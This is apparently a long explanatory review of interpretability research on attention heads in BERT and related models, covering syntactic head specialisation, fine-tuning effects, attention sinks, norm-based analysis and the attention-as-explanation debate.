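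They kept only participants of at most three tokens and sentences of at most 12 tokens, because longer sentences are more likely to contain unmarked frames. They also dropped sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart, so that a head could not score well just by attending to a neighbouring token. This left 473 sentences. For each head, they took the largest attention weight among the token pairs in each sentence's annotated link, then averaged these values over all the sentences.

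Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads give "he" a high weight when updating "agitated". For comparison, attention spread evenly over 12 tokens would give each a weight of 0.083.

Kovaleva and colleagues report that both values are above the 99th percentile for all heads. This means little if they calculated the percentile from the 144 averages, because 1% of 144 is 1.44, so the top two heads would normally exceed it whatever the data looked like. They describe the result as "limited evidence" that specialised heads may capture some relations.

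The test could also have missed heads. It averaged over all kinds of participants, so a head that linked only sellers to their verbs would have scored low on most sentences. Because it excluded neighbouring words, it also couldn't detect a head that tracks participants mainly at short range.

When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled either of the two heads in the fine-tuned models, accuracy did not drop on any of the GLUE tasks. They infer that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this semantic information. But other heads may supply the same information when one of the two is missing, which disabling heads one at a time can't rule out. The tasks may also seldom require identifying who did what to whom.

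### What fine-tuning changed

Kovaleva and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP, and Sun and Marasović found the same on their five tasks. Fine-tuning raised scores by an average of 35.9 points, and Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the last two layers encode task-specific features while the earlier ones hold more general information. The comparison covers only attention weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so some of the improvement may come from changes in lower layers that barely alter the maps.

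The papers disagree about what the changed heads attend to. Rogers and colleagues write that fine-tuning made attention focus on SEP rather than on linguistically interpretable patterns. The original study attributes the columns on special tokens to pre-training, and reports only that SEP or punctuation got the most weight when the fine-tuned models updated CLS in the last layer. Pande and colleagues found that fine-tuning instead reduced attention to SEP in the last four layers, left attention to CLS about the same and increased attention within the current sentence. If heads attend to SEP when their function doesn't apply, as Clark and colleagues suggested, the decrease would mean that these heads' functions applied more often after fine-tuning.

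None of these papers found that fine-tuning made attention more syntactic, which isn't surprising for tasks of this kind. A BERT trained from random weights on only the labelled film reviews still classified 80.5% of reviews correctly, compared with 92% for one that was pre-trained and then fine-tuned. A model can evidently do much of this task without the grammar that pre-training provides.

### Little visible is not little computed

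In the study, between 39% and 68% of the attention maps had one of the four regular shapes, depending on the task, and at least the vertical ones show no linguistic relation between words. The heads behind these maps may still compute something linguistic, because the maps show only attention weights and leave out the contents of the vectors.

Above the first layer, a token's vector already includes information from other tokens. Lasri and colleagues found that a subject's grammatical number reaches the verb largely through the words in between. A head that copied this information from one word to the next would help BERT with agreement, but its attention map would show only a diagonal stripe.

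Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, traced the outputs of heads in pre-trained BERT back to the original words. They measured how strongly a head's output $o_j$ for token *j* responds to small changes in the input embedding $e_i$ of each token *i*, and turned the responses into shares:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial o_j / \partial e_i \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert \partial o_j / \partial e_k \rVert}$$

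In the first layers, these shares resembled the attention weights. After four layers, their correlation with the weights was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. When Pascual and colleagues compared examples of the five patterns, heads with vertical and diagonal maps drew on the input words much as heterogeneous heads did. A head that attends to SEP in a middle layer can collect information from the whole text, because the SEP vector already contains it. Of the five patterns, only the block pattern remained visible, and it did not persist beyond layer 4.

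This shows which words influence a head's output, but not whether that influence has anything to do with grammar. The vertical heads could be passing on only rough information about the topic. But given this result, we can't conclude that a head has no access to the words just because it attends only to SEP.

Part of an attention map may not affect the head's output. If two tokens have the same value vector, a head can shift weight from one to the other without changing its output. Similar cancellations are always possible in BERT-base when an input has more than 64 tokens, because each value vector has only 64 numbers. Sun and Marasović removed the part of each map that cancels out and classified the remainder. The share of vertical maps fell from 18–36% to 5–15%. On four of the five tasks, most of that share moved to the block class. The heterogeneous share changed by less than five points,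 except on STS-B, where it fell from 50.4% to 39.4%. The classifier was trained on unaltered maps, so its labels for the altered ones are less certain.

Heads with similar attention maps can also produce different outputs. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reports that nearly all heads in the last layers of the model it examined had column-shaped maps. In one of those layers, most heads produced similar output vectors for nearby tokens, but one head did so for identical tokens anywhere in the text.

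## Do attention weights show what a head contributes?

How much a token adds to a head's output depends on its attention weight and on the vector that the weight multiplies. If that vector is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing, even if it receives nearly all of the head's attention weight. Vertical maps, where most of the weight falls on special tokens, may therefore be a poor guide to what their heads compute.

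### Weight times vector

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_j$, which the layer then multiplies by a further matrix. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately, so one can write what a single head passes on for token *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \qquad\qquad f(x_j) = v_j\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* from the layer below, $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix, and $f(x_j)$ is called the transformed vector.

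Suppose a head is updating "sold" and can draw on only two tokens, with transformed vectors of two numbers each:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| "studio" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |

SEP has nine times the weight of "studio" but contributes less than a fifth as much. Because the two weights must add up to 1, a large weight on SEP still shortens the head's output by leaving little weight for "studio". If the head swapped the two weights, its output would change from (0.39, 0.4) to (2.71, 3.6), which is about eight times as long.

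In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length (or norm) of each weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. They applied this method to pre-trained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that SEP, CLS, full stops and commas receive large attention weights but generally contribute little when measured by norm.

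For special tokens and punctuation, attention weight and vector length partly offset each other. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. For ordinary words, the weight is probably a reasonable guide to the contribution, because the lengths vary only moderately. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length averaged 22% of the mean.

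Common words also tend to have shorter transformed vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT apparently reduces the contribution of uninformative words such as "the" by shortening their vectors, which an attention map can't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a task with known answers. They used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with its German counterpart. At the best layer, matching the word the model was about to produce gave an error rate of 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with norms. Matching the word it had just received gave 29.8% and 25.0%.

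The norm can make two contributions look important even when they point in opposite directions and cancel out in the sum. It also measures only how much a token adds, so a large contribution may have nothing to do with grammar.

### Attending to SEP as a way to do nothing

Clark and colleagues had already suspected that attention to SEP is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, over half of all attention goes to SEP. Most of their inputs were 128 tokens long with two SEP tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given SEP about 1/64 of the total.

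*What Does BERT Look At?* reports that SEP gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other SEP. This is evidence against the explanation that SEP collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because we would then expect SEP to attend broadly to the passage.

Individual heads fit the do-nothing hypothesis better. In the tenth head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. A softmax can't give every token a weight of zero, so the weight must go somewhere even when there is no verb to link a word to. SEP is a convenient place for it because SEP is in every input and training never masks it.

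Clark and colleagues also measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to SEP becomes heavy, the response to SEP's weight is very small. The decomposition above suggests why. If *L* is the loss and one weight changes while the others stay fixed, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

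so a short transformed vector tends to give a small gradient. The small gradients and the small norms are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, because a short vector for SEP would produce both.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attending more or less to SEP doesn't substantially change BERT's output. This is strictly true only if the other weights stay the same, which the softmax doesn't allow. The content of SEP's vector adds little, but moving weight from SEP to a word can change the output a lot, as it did in the example with "studio".

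This affects how to count heads by the shape of their attention maps. A head that tracks direct objects would produce a vertical map for a sentence with no direct object, and Kovaleva and colleagues would have classed that map as lacking linguistic structure. A head that tracks a rare relation could produce vertical maps for most inputs.

### Attention sinks in newer models

Heads in newer models also put much of their weight on tokens with little meaning, usually the first token of the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run next-word models on endless text by storing only the most recent tokens, but the models failed as soon as the first tokens were discarded.

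Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four tokens, so their content hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a head distribute all its attention even when no token is a good match. In a next-word model, the first token is well placed to receive the surplus because every later token can attend to it. The first token doesn't have this advantage in BERT, where every token can attend to every other. In their attention maps for one sentence, SEP was the sink in most layers of BERT-base.

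*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by training small next-word models with altered attention. In some models, each head had an extra slot to attend to, with a learned key and a fixed value vector. In others, a sigmoid replaced the softmax. It computes each weight separately, so the weights need not add up to 1. A head counted as having a sink if it gave one position more than 30% of its weight on average.

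| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra slot | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax, extra slot with a value of zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, extra slot with a value vector of length 20 | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

Most heads attended to the slot instead of the first token when the slot added nothing to the output, but they attended to the first token again when the slot added a long vector. Sinks nearly disappeared when the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1, and returned when the sum was fixed again. This is stronger evidence for the do-nothing hypothesis than any measurement on BERT, because Gu and colleagues changed the supposed cause and the sinks changed with it. They also found that the first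 token in Llama 3 8B has much shorter value vectors than other tokens, just as SEP has short transformed vectors in BERT.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that behaves much like BERT's direct-object head. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models need attention sinks, based on tasks that depend on a trigger like the apostrophe.

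Barbero and colleagues also explain that doing nothing is useful because sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention step mixes the vectors of different tokens, and after many steps they could become too similar to tell apart. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the opening marker.

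If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads had a strong sink in the model with 8 billion parameters, and 78% did in the one with 405 billion. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

It is unclear how far this applies to BERT, which has only 12 layers and mixes information in both directions. Sinks can't be the only way to control mixing, because the 1-billion-parameter sigmoid model that Gu and colleagues trained had almost no sinks, yet its loss was only slightly higher than the softmax model's (3.10 against 3.07). A sigmoid head can keep its output near zero by giving every token a small weight.

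### What a token's vector contains by the middle layers

Even where an attention weight reflects a large contribution, the attention map doesn't show what information the head received, because above layer 1 each token's vector also contains information from other tokens.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT-base in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They calculated gradient shares for the output of each whole layer, whereas Pascual and colleagues later calculated them for single heads. The median share from the token's own input embedding was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12.

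The inputs had 58 tokens on average, so an even mixture would give each about 1.7%. The original word is thus still prominent at the top of the model. It was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two layers another token contributed more for 30% of tokens.

The vectors can also still be matched to their input tokens in most cases. After a learned linear map, the nearest input embedding from the same text was the correct one for 93% of tokens at layer 12. Li and Subramani's probes recovered only about half of the lemmas at BERT's top layer, but their test was harder because it had thousands of candidates instead of a few dozen. Labelling a row of an attention map "Disney" is therefore reasonable, as long as one doesn't assume that the vector contains only information about that word.

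Because BERT's layers mix information between tokens, a head's attention map can look quite different from the input words that contribute to its output. Pascual and colleagues found that heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to preceding tokens and heads in later layers mostly to following ones. When they traced the outputs back to the input words, this contrast largely disappeared above layer 4. The vectors of the following tokens already contain much of the preceding text, so a head that attends to them also picks up what came before.

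The same method made heads with vertical and diagonal maps resemble heterogeneous ones. Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT uses SEP to store general context, which seems to contradict the do-nothing hypothesis. But the shares they calculate add up to 1 for each head and token, so even a head whose output is almost zero has a full set of shares, which can be spread over the whole text. The shares show which words a head's output depends on, but not whether the head adds much to the layer.

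Kobayashi and colleagues object to gradients for a related reason. If a head's output is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, a gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in $x_j$, not how large $f(x_j)$ is. This also weakens a check by Pascual and colleagues, who found that attention weights and gradient shares for the layer directly below had a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. If one treats the weights as fixed, the gradient for token *j* is its weight times a matrix that is the same for all tokens, so the share equals the weight by construction. The agreement therefore can't show that weights measure contributions.

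The two accounts of SEP are compatible if its vector contains general context but most heads take little from it. That would fit both the broad gradient shares and the small norms. It would not settle whether the little they take affects BERT's output.

### Attention as explanation

Researchers have also argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched for other attention weights that would give the same predictions in trained classifiers. One model classified a film review as negative and put much of its attention weight on the word "waste". When they moved that weight to "was", the prediction stayed the same.

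Their models were mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer, so the experiments didn't test BERT's heads directly. One comparison is still relevant because it shows the effect of mixing information from different words into each vector. For film reviews, attention weights had a correlation of 0.37 with gradient-based word importance in the recurrent network, and about 0.65 in a simpler model where each vector depended on only one word.

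Brunner and colleagues proved that a single head in BERT can also give the same output with different attention weights if the input is long enough. Suppose three tokens have the one-number value vectors 1, 2 and 3. A head that splits its weight equally between the first and third tokens outputs 2, and so does a head that puts all its weight on the second.

Their method, which Sun and Marasović later used, removes the part of the attention weights that cancels out. This erased the peak in attention to SEP in the middle layers. The method is less general than the norm because it removes nothing from the weights for most inputs of up to 64 tokens, even if SEP's vector has a very small norm.

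Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that one can't replace attention weights at will, because a model computes them with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. They also argued that an explanation isn't wrong just because another one is possible.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether learned attention weights were arbitrary by using them in a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, the classifier scored an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On one of the four datasets, however, the weights from the model trained to attend differently did as well as the originals.

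Much of this dispute is about which input words are responsible for a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends identifying those words with methods designed for the task instead of attention. The question about single heads is narrower. If a head gives verbs a high weight whenever it updates their objects, its query and key matrices must respond to something that distinguishes those verbs from other words. This is true even if other weights would have produced the same output. But this pattern doesn't show how much information the head takes from the verb or whether BERT needs it.

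## Can attention heads pick out grammatical relations?

The shape of an attention map doesn't show which words a head links. To find out, Clark and colleagues compared the attention weights of all 144 heads in pre-trained BERT-base with linguists' parses of the same sentences.

### One head at a time

Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. Given a word, the head's prediction is whichever other word has the largest attention weight. In "Disney said it sold the studio", a head that tracks direct objects should link "studio" to "sold". They tested both directions, because "studio" could attend to "sold" or "sold" to "studio". They ignored CLS and SEP, which made little difference for most heads. Where BERT splits a word into several tokens, they added up the attention going to those tokens and averaged the attention coming from them.

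A fixed-offset baseline shows how well position alone would do. It always picks the word a set number of places away, using the number that works best for each relation. For direct objects, it picks the word two places to the left, as from "studio" to "sold" in "sold the studio", and is correct 40.0% of the time.

The table shows ten of the results. Head 8-10 is the tenth head of layer 8.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed offset | Lead |
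|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | "studio" → "sold" | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| Determiner | "the" → "studio" | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" → "sold" | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Object of a preposition | "bank" → "to" | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Possessive | "Disney's" → "studio" | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 32.8 |
| Subject | "it" → "sold" | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 13.0 |
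| Adjective | "old" → "studio" | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 7.3 |
| Preposition | "to" → "sold" | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 4.9 |
| Noun modifier | "film" → "studio" | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 0.2 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 8.2 |

The best heads for direct objects, determiners and objects of prepositions are far more accurate than always choosing the word at any fixed distance. For noun modifiers, the best head, 4-10, is no better than always choosing the next word. The same head is also the best for passive auxiliaries, where it is correct 82.5% of the time and choosing the next word is correct only 40.5% of the time. It must therefore respond to something besides position, although its score on noun modifiers doesn't show this.

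No attention head does well on all relations together. The best gets 34.5 UAS (the percentage of words whose syntactic head it identifies), compared with 26.3 for always choosing the next word. This is expected if heads specialize, since one that tracks only direct objects will be wrong about most other words.

Heads don't always match linguists' conventions. In "Disney's studio", the annotation marks "Disney" as the word that depends on "studio", but head 7-6 attends to "'s" instead. Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct. They take such disagreements as a sign that BERT learned these patterns from its training text rather than by copying a human design.

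The accuracy for a relation is measured only on words that have that relation, so a head that linked every word to the nearest verb would also score well on direct objects. Head 8-10 seems more selective, because words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure this.

### A head for coreference

Coreference is harder because the linked words are usually further apart. In documents shortened to 128 tokens, Clark and colleagues counted how often the main word of a mention, such as a pronoun or a name, attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing.

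| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |

Head 5-4 performs almost as well as a system that also checks whether two mentions agree in number and gender. It beats the word-matching rule by 17 points on pronouns and 18 on other nouns, so it must do more than match identical words. Clark and colleagues suggest that it also matches synonyms.

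The coreference head is in layer 5, while eight of the nine heads that scored best on individual grammatical relations are in layers 6 to 9. This order is odd if coreference comes after syntax. It is still consistent with the probes that recover coreference best near the top, because the layer 5 head may resolve the easier cases and later layers may add what the harder ones need.

### Choosing the best of many heads

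With 144 heads and two directions, there are 288 candidates for each relation, so the best candidate's score will overstate its accuracy. If all 288 had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, luck alone would raise the best score in a test on 1,000 words to about 74%. Clark and colleagues don't mention choosing the heads on different sentences from those used to score them. A lead of four or five points, as for prepositions, is therefore weak evidence unless the test set was large, though luck can't explain a lead of 40 points.

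Choosing the best head from an untrained model directly measures the effect of selection. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, did this with BERT-large, which has 384 heads. They used different sentences and another annotation scheme, and ignored the direction of each link.

| Relation | Trained BERT-large | Fixed offset | Untrained BERT-large |
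|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

The trained model's results closely match those of Clark and colleagues for direct objects, determiners and subjects. For five of the six relations, the best untrained heads score far below the fixed offsets, so picking the best of hundreds of heads isn't enough to produce the trained model's scores.

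The exception is clauses that serve as subjects, as in "what she said surprised him", where the best untrained head is only 3.7 points below the fixed offset. All the published scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the data contained only 27 examples. Luck raises the best score among 384 heads more when there are fewer examples. Htut and colleagues report that fine-tuning on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, raised the score for this relation from 48.1% to 63.0%, a difference of four examples if there were 27.

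They also fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, the grammar task that Kovaleva and colleagues had left out. Training the model to recognise ungrammatical sentences made no substantial difference to how well its attention heads picked out grammatical relations. The best score for direct objects, for example, went from 86.4% to 84.2%.

Selection also affects the claim about "most" heads. Clark and colleagues published results for fourteen relations, five of which they included because heads did well on them. Nine heads, or 6% of the total, produced the best scores for all fourteen. Others may track the same relations almost as well, but a list of the best head for each relation doesn't show how many.

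### Combining all the heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, the syntactic information in the attention maps should be greater than any one head suggests. Clark and colleagues measured it by training a probe on the maps of all 144 heads. For each word *j*, the probe gives every other word *i* a probability of being its syntactic head:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

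Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word *i* to word *j* in head *k*, and $\alpha^k_{ji}$ is the weight in the opposite direction. The 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$ determine how much each head counts in each direction. They are learned from parsed sentences, while BERT's own weights stay fixed.

This probe gives a head the same importance for every pair of words, although a determiner head is useful only for words like "the". A second version therefore lets the importance depend on the words:

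$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} W_k(v_i \oplus v_j)\, \alpha^k_{ij} + U_k(v_i \oplus v_j)\, \alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ come from GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context, and ⊕ joins them end to end. $W_k$ and $U_k$ are learned lists of weights. For "the" and "cat", the probe can learn to rely mostly on head 8-11.

| Information used | UAS |
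|---|---|
| Always the next word | 26 |
| Attention from a BERT with random weights, and word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words | 58 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Attention and word vectors | 77 |

The random control keeps BERT's trained word and position embeddings but replaces all its other weights with random numbers. Its score of 30 shows that the probe can't learn to parse from arbitrary attention maps, even with word vectors. The baseline that scores 58 is a stronger comparison because it uses both the words and the distances between them. The probe with BERT's attention maps scores 19 points higher than this baseline, but the two classifiers differ in design, so the gap may not all come from the maps.

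Clark and colleagues note that the score of 77 is close to the structural probe's score of about 80, and suggest that BERT's vectors contain little syntactic information beyond what is in its attention maps. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, because the structural probe ignored the direction of links, used only one layer, and had no separate word vectors.

### Whole trees from one head

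A head could score poorly on the most-attended-word test and still contain a usable parse tree, because the correct word might receive the second- or third-highest attention weight. Htut and colleagues tested this with a maximum spanning tree algorithm, which treats each attention weight as the strength of a possible link between two words and selects the tree that joins all the words with the greatest total strength. Because the links must form a tree, the algorithm can correct some cases where the most-attended word is wrong.

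The best trees built from trained models' attention were clearly better than those from an untrained model, but only slightly better than a baseline tree that links each word to the next. This was even though Htut and colleagues gave their algorithm the correct root of each sentence, which the baseline didn't have. They conclude that some of BERT's heads specialize in particular grammatical relations, but no single head can parse whole sentences.

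The method also assumes that syntactically linked words always receive more attention than unlinked ones. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) rejects this assumption because two words may also attend to each other when they refer to the same thing or have similar meanings. Head 5-4 would produce many of these non-syntactic links.

Sentences can also be described as nested phrases rather than dependencies. Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, looked for these phrases using a method from *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020). The method assumes that words in the same phrase distribute their attention similarly. It measures how much attention differs between each pair of neighbouring words, splits the sentence where the difference is largest, and then splits each part in the same way.

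English phrases tend to branch to the right, as in "[sold [the [old studio]]]", so Luo built in this tendency by adding a bonus $b_i$ to the difference at each gap *i*:

$$b_i = 1.5\, \bar{d}\left(1 - \frac{i-1}{m-1}\right)$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference and *m* is the number of gaps between words. The bonus is largest at the first gap and falls to zero at the last. If a head's differences were the same at every gap, the method would therefore always split off the first word and produce a purely right-branching tree.

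Such trees score 39.46 F1, and the best of BERT's 144 heads scores 39.47. On whole sentences, no head improved on the tendency Luo had built in.

The results for separate phrase types are more favourable. The best heads recovered 46.5% of noun phrases, compared with 24.9% for right-branching trees, and 57.3% of prepositional phrases, compared with 42.4%. For verb phrases, the best head was slightly worse than the baseline (68.8% against 71.8%). These figures don't count the false phrases a head proposes, and Luo chose the best head separately for each type. They still suggest that heads specialise in types of phrase, as they do in types of dependency.

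### Distractor nouns

Natural sentences rarely separate grammar from other cues, so Lin and colleagues wrote artificial ones with a misleading noun. In "the cat near the dogs does sleep", the verb should attend to "cat" and not to the distractor "dogs". They averaged the attention over all twelve heads of a layer and calculated a confusion score:

$$\mathrm{confusion} = -\log_2 \frac{a_1}{a_1 + a_2}$$

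Here $a_1$ is the average weight between the verb and its subject, and $a_2$ is the average weight between the verb and the distractor. The score is 0 if the subject gets all the weight and 1 if the two nouns get equal weight.

| Sentence | Mean confusion |
|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 |
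| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 |

A score of 0.81 corresponds to a 57% share for the subject, and 0.97 to 51%, so the verb attends only slightly more to its subject than to the distractor. The small differences between scores still follow grammar. Confusion is lower when the distractor differs from the subject in number, and when it is inside a relative clause, which people also find easier. Confusion also falls by about 0.06 with each deeper layer.

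For reflexive pronouns, Lin and colleagues compared "the lord could comfort the wizard by himself" with "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself". "Himself" can grammatically refer to the wizard in the first sentence but not to the prince in the second. The confusion scores were nearly the same, at 1.01 and 0.99. Replacing "wizard" with "witch" and "prince" with "princess" lowered the scores to 0.92 and 0.89, so gender had more effect than sentence structure.

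These results are compatible with specialist heads, because averaging over a layer's heads would hide them. If one head gave all its weight to the subject and the other eleven divided theirs equally between the nouns, the subject's share would be only 54% and the confusion score 0.88. Lin and colleagues also measured attention from the verb to its subject, whereas for nearly every relation that Clark and colleagues tested, the best head attended from the dependent word to its syntactic head.

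### Other languages

English has fairly rigid word order, so a head that tracks position can appear to track syntax. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, therefore tested multilingual BERT on 1,000 sentences translated into 18 languages. For each pair of words, they multiplied the attention weights in the two directions. They then extracted the maximum spanning tree and counted correct links regardless of direction. The baseline linked all neighbouring words. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the model to parse.

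| Language | Neighbouring words | Best head before fine-tuning | Its score | Best score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 10-8 | 53 | 78 |
| German | 36 | 10-8 | 49 | 76 |
| English | 36 | 10-8 | 47 | 71 |
| Korean | 55 | 9-2 | 64 | 64 |
| Hindi | 46 | 2-3 | 48 | 72 |
| French | 40 | 2-3 | 41 | 45 |
| Chinese | 41 | 2-3 | 42 | 38 |

The best pre-trained head beat the baseline in every language, but by only one or two points in French, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Margins that small are weak evidence when the best head is picked from 144. The results for head 10-8 are more convincing. It was the best head in seven languages, with leads of 6 to 13 points, and a head that came first by luck in one language would be unlikely to do so in six others. However, the sentences are translations of one another, so the languages aren't fully independent tests.

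The Hindi results for subjects separate grammar from position better than any English test. Head 3-9 correctly linked 60% of subjects to their verbs in English and 52% in Hindi. Guessing by the best fixed distance between the two words was right 39% of the time in English but only 10% in Hindi, where objects and other words often come between the subject and the verb. Kovaleva and colleagues had suggested studying verb-final languages for this reason.

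Fine-tuning on parsing raised the best score in most languages, often by more than 20 points. This supports Kondratyuk and Straka's suggestion that a BERT trained to parse develops syntactic attention patterns. However, Ravishankar and colleagues extracted the trees from the same sentences they had used for fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may be memorisation.

They also fine-tuned parts of the model separately. Updating only the value matrices gave an English score of 64, about the same as the 65 from updating the query and key matrices. They found this surprising because attention weights come from queries and keys. One possible explanation is that new value matrices in one layer change the vectors from which the next layer computes its queries and keys. If so, the model may have learned the syntax somewhere other than in the head with the syntactic map.

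### Next-word models and larger models

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) calculated the share of each head's attention that connected grammatically related words in GPT-2 small. Words in GPT-2 can't attend to later ones, so attention can link each pair in only one direction. They left out attention to the first token, which received 57% of the total. The share was highest in the middle layers, where probes also find syntax most easily.

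The best head had a share of 42%, but it attended to the previous word almost regardless of the text. In these sentences, the previous word was grammatically related to the current one 42% of the time. A head can therefore get the highest share without tracking grammar, which is why Clark and colleagues' fixed-offset baseline is important. Other patterns in GPT-2 are harder to explain by position. The five heads that attended most to determiners were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three.

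Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tracked how such heads develop during training in small GPT-2 models and Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They chose the best head for each relation and averaged the results, so their UAS isn't comparable with the 34.5 for a single head. In the Pythia models, UAS rose abruptly after about 512 million tokens, and scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP rose soon afterwards.

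Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied the amount of training text instead, training BERTs with four layers of eight heads on between 1,000 and 60,000 passages. The best head's UAS stayed low on small datasets and rose sharply with enough text. The scores for subjects, determiners, compounds and prepositions all rose at about the same dataset size. Every model had the same number of heads, so this is further evidence that picking the best head from many doesn't by itself produce syntactic heads.

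The training text must also contain suitable cues. In normal English, function words such as "the" and "of" are frequent, predict the structure around them and mark the edges of phrases. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained GPT-2 models on altered English and found that heads specialised in function words when the text kept all three properties.

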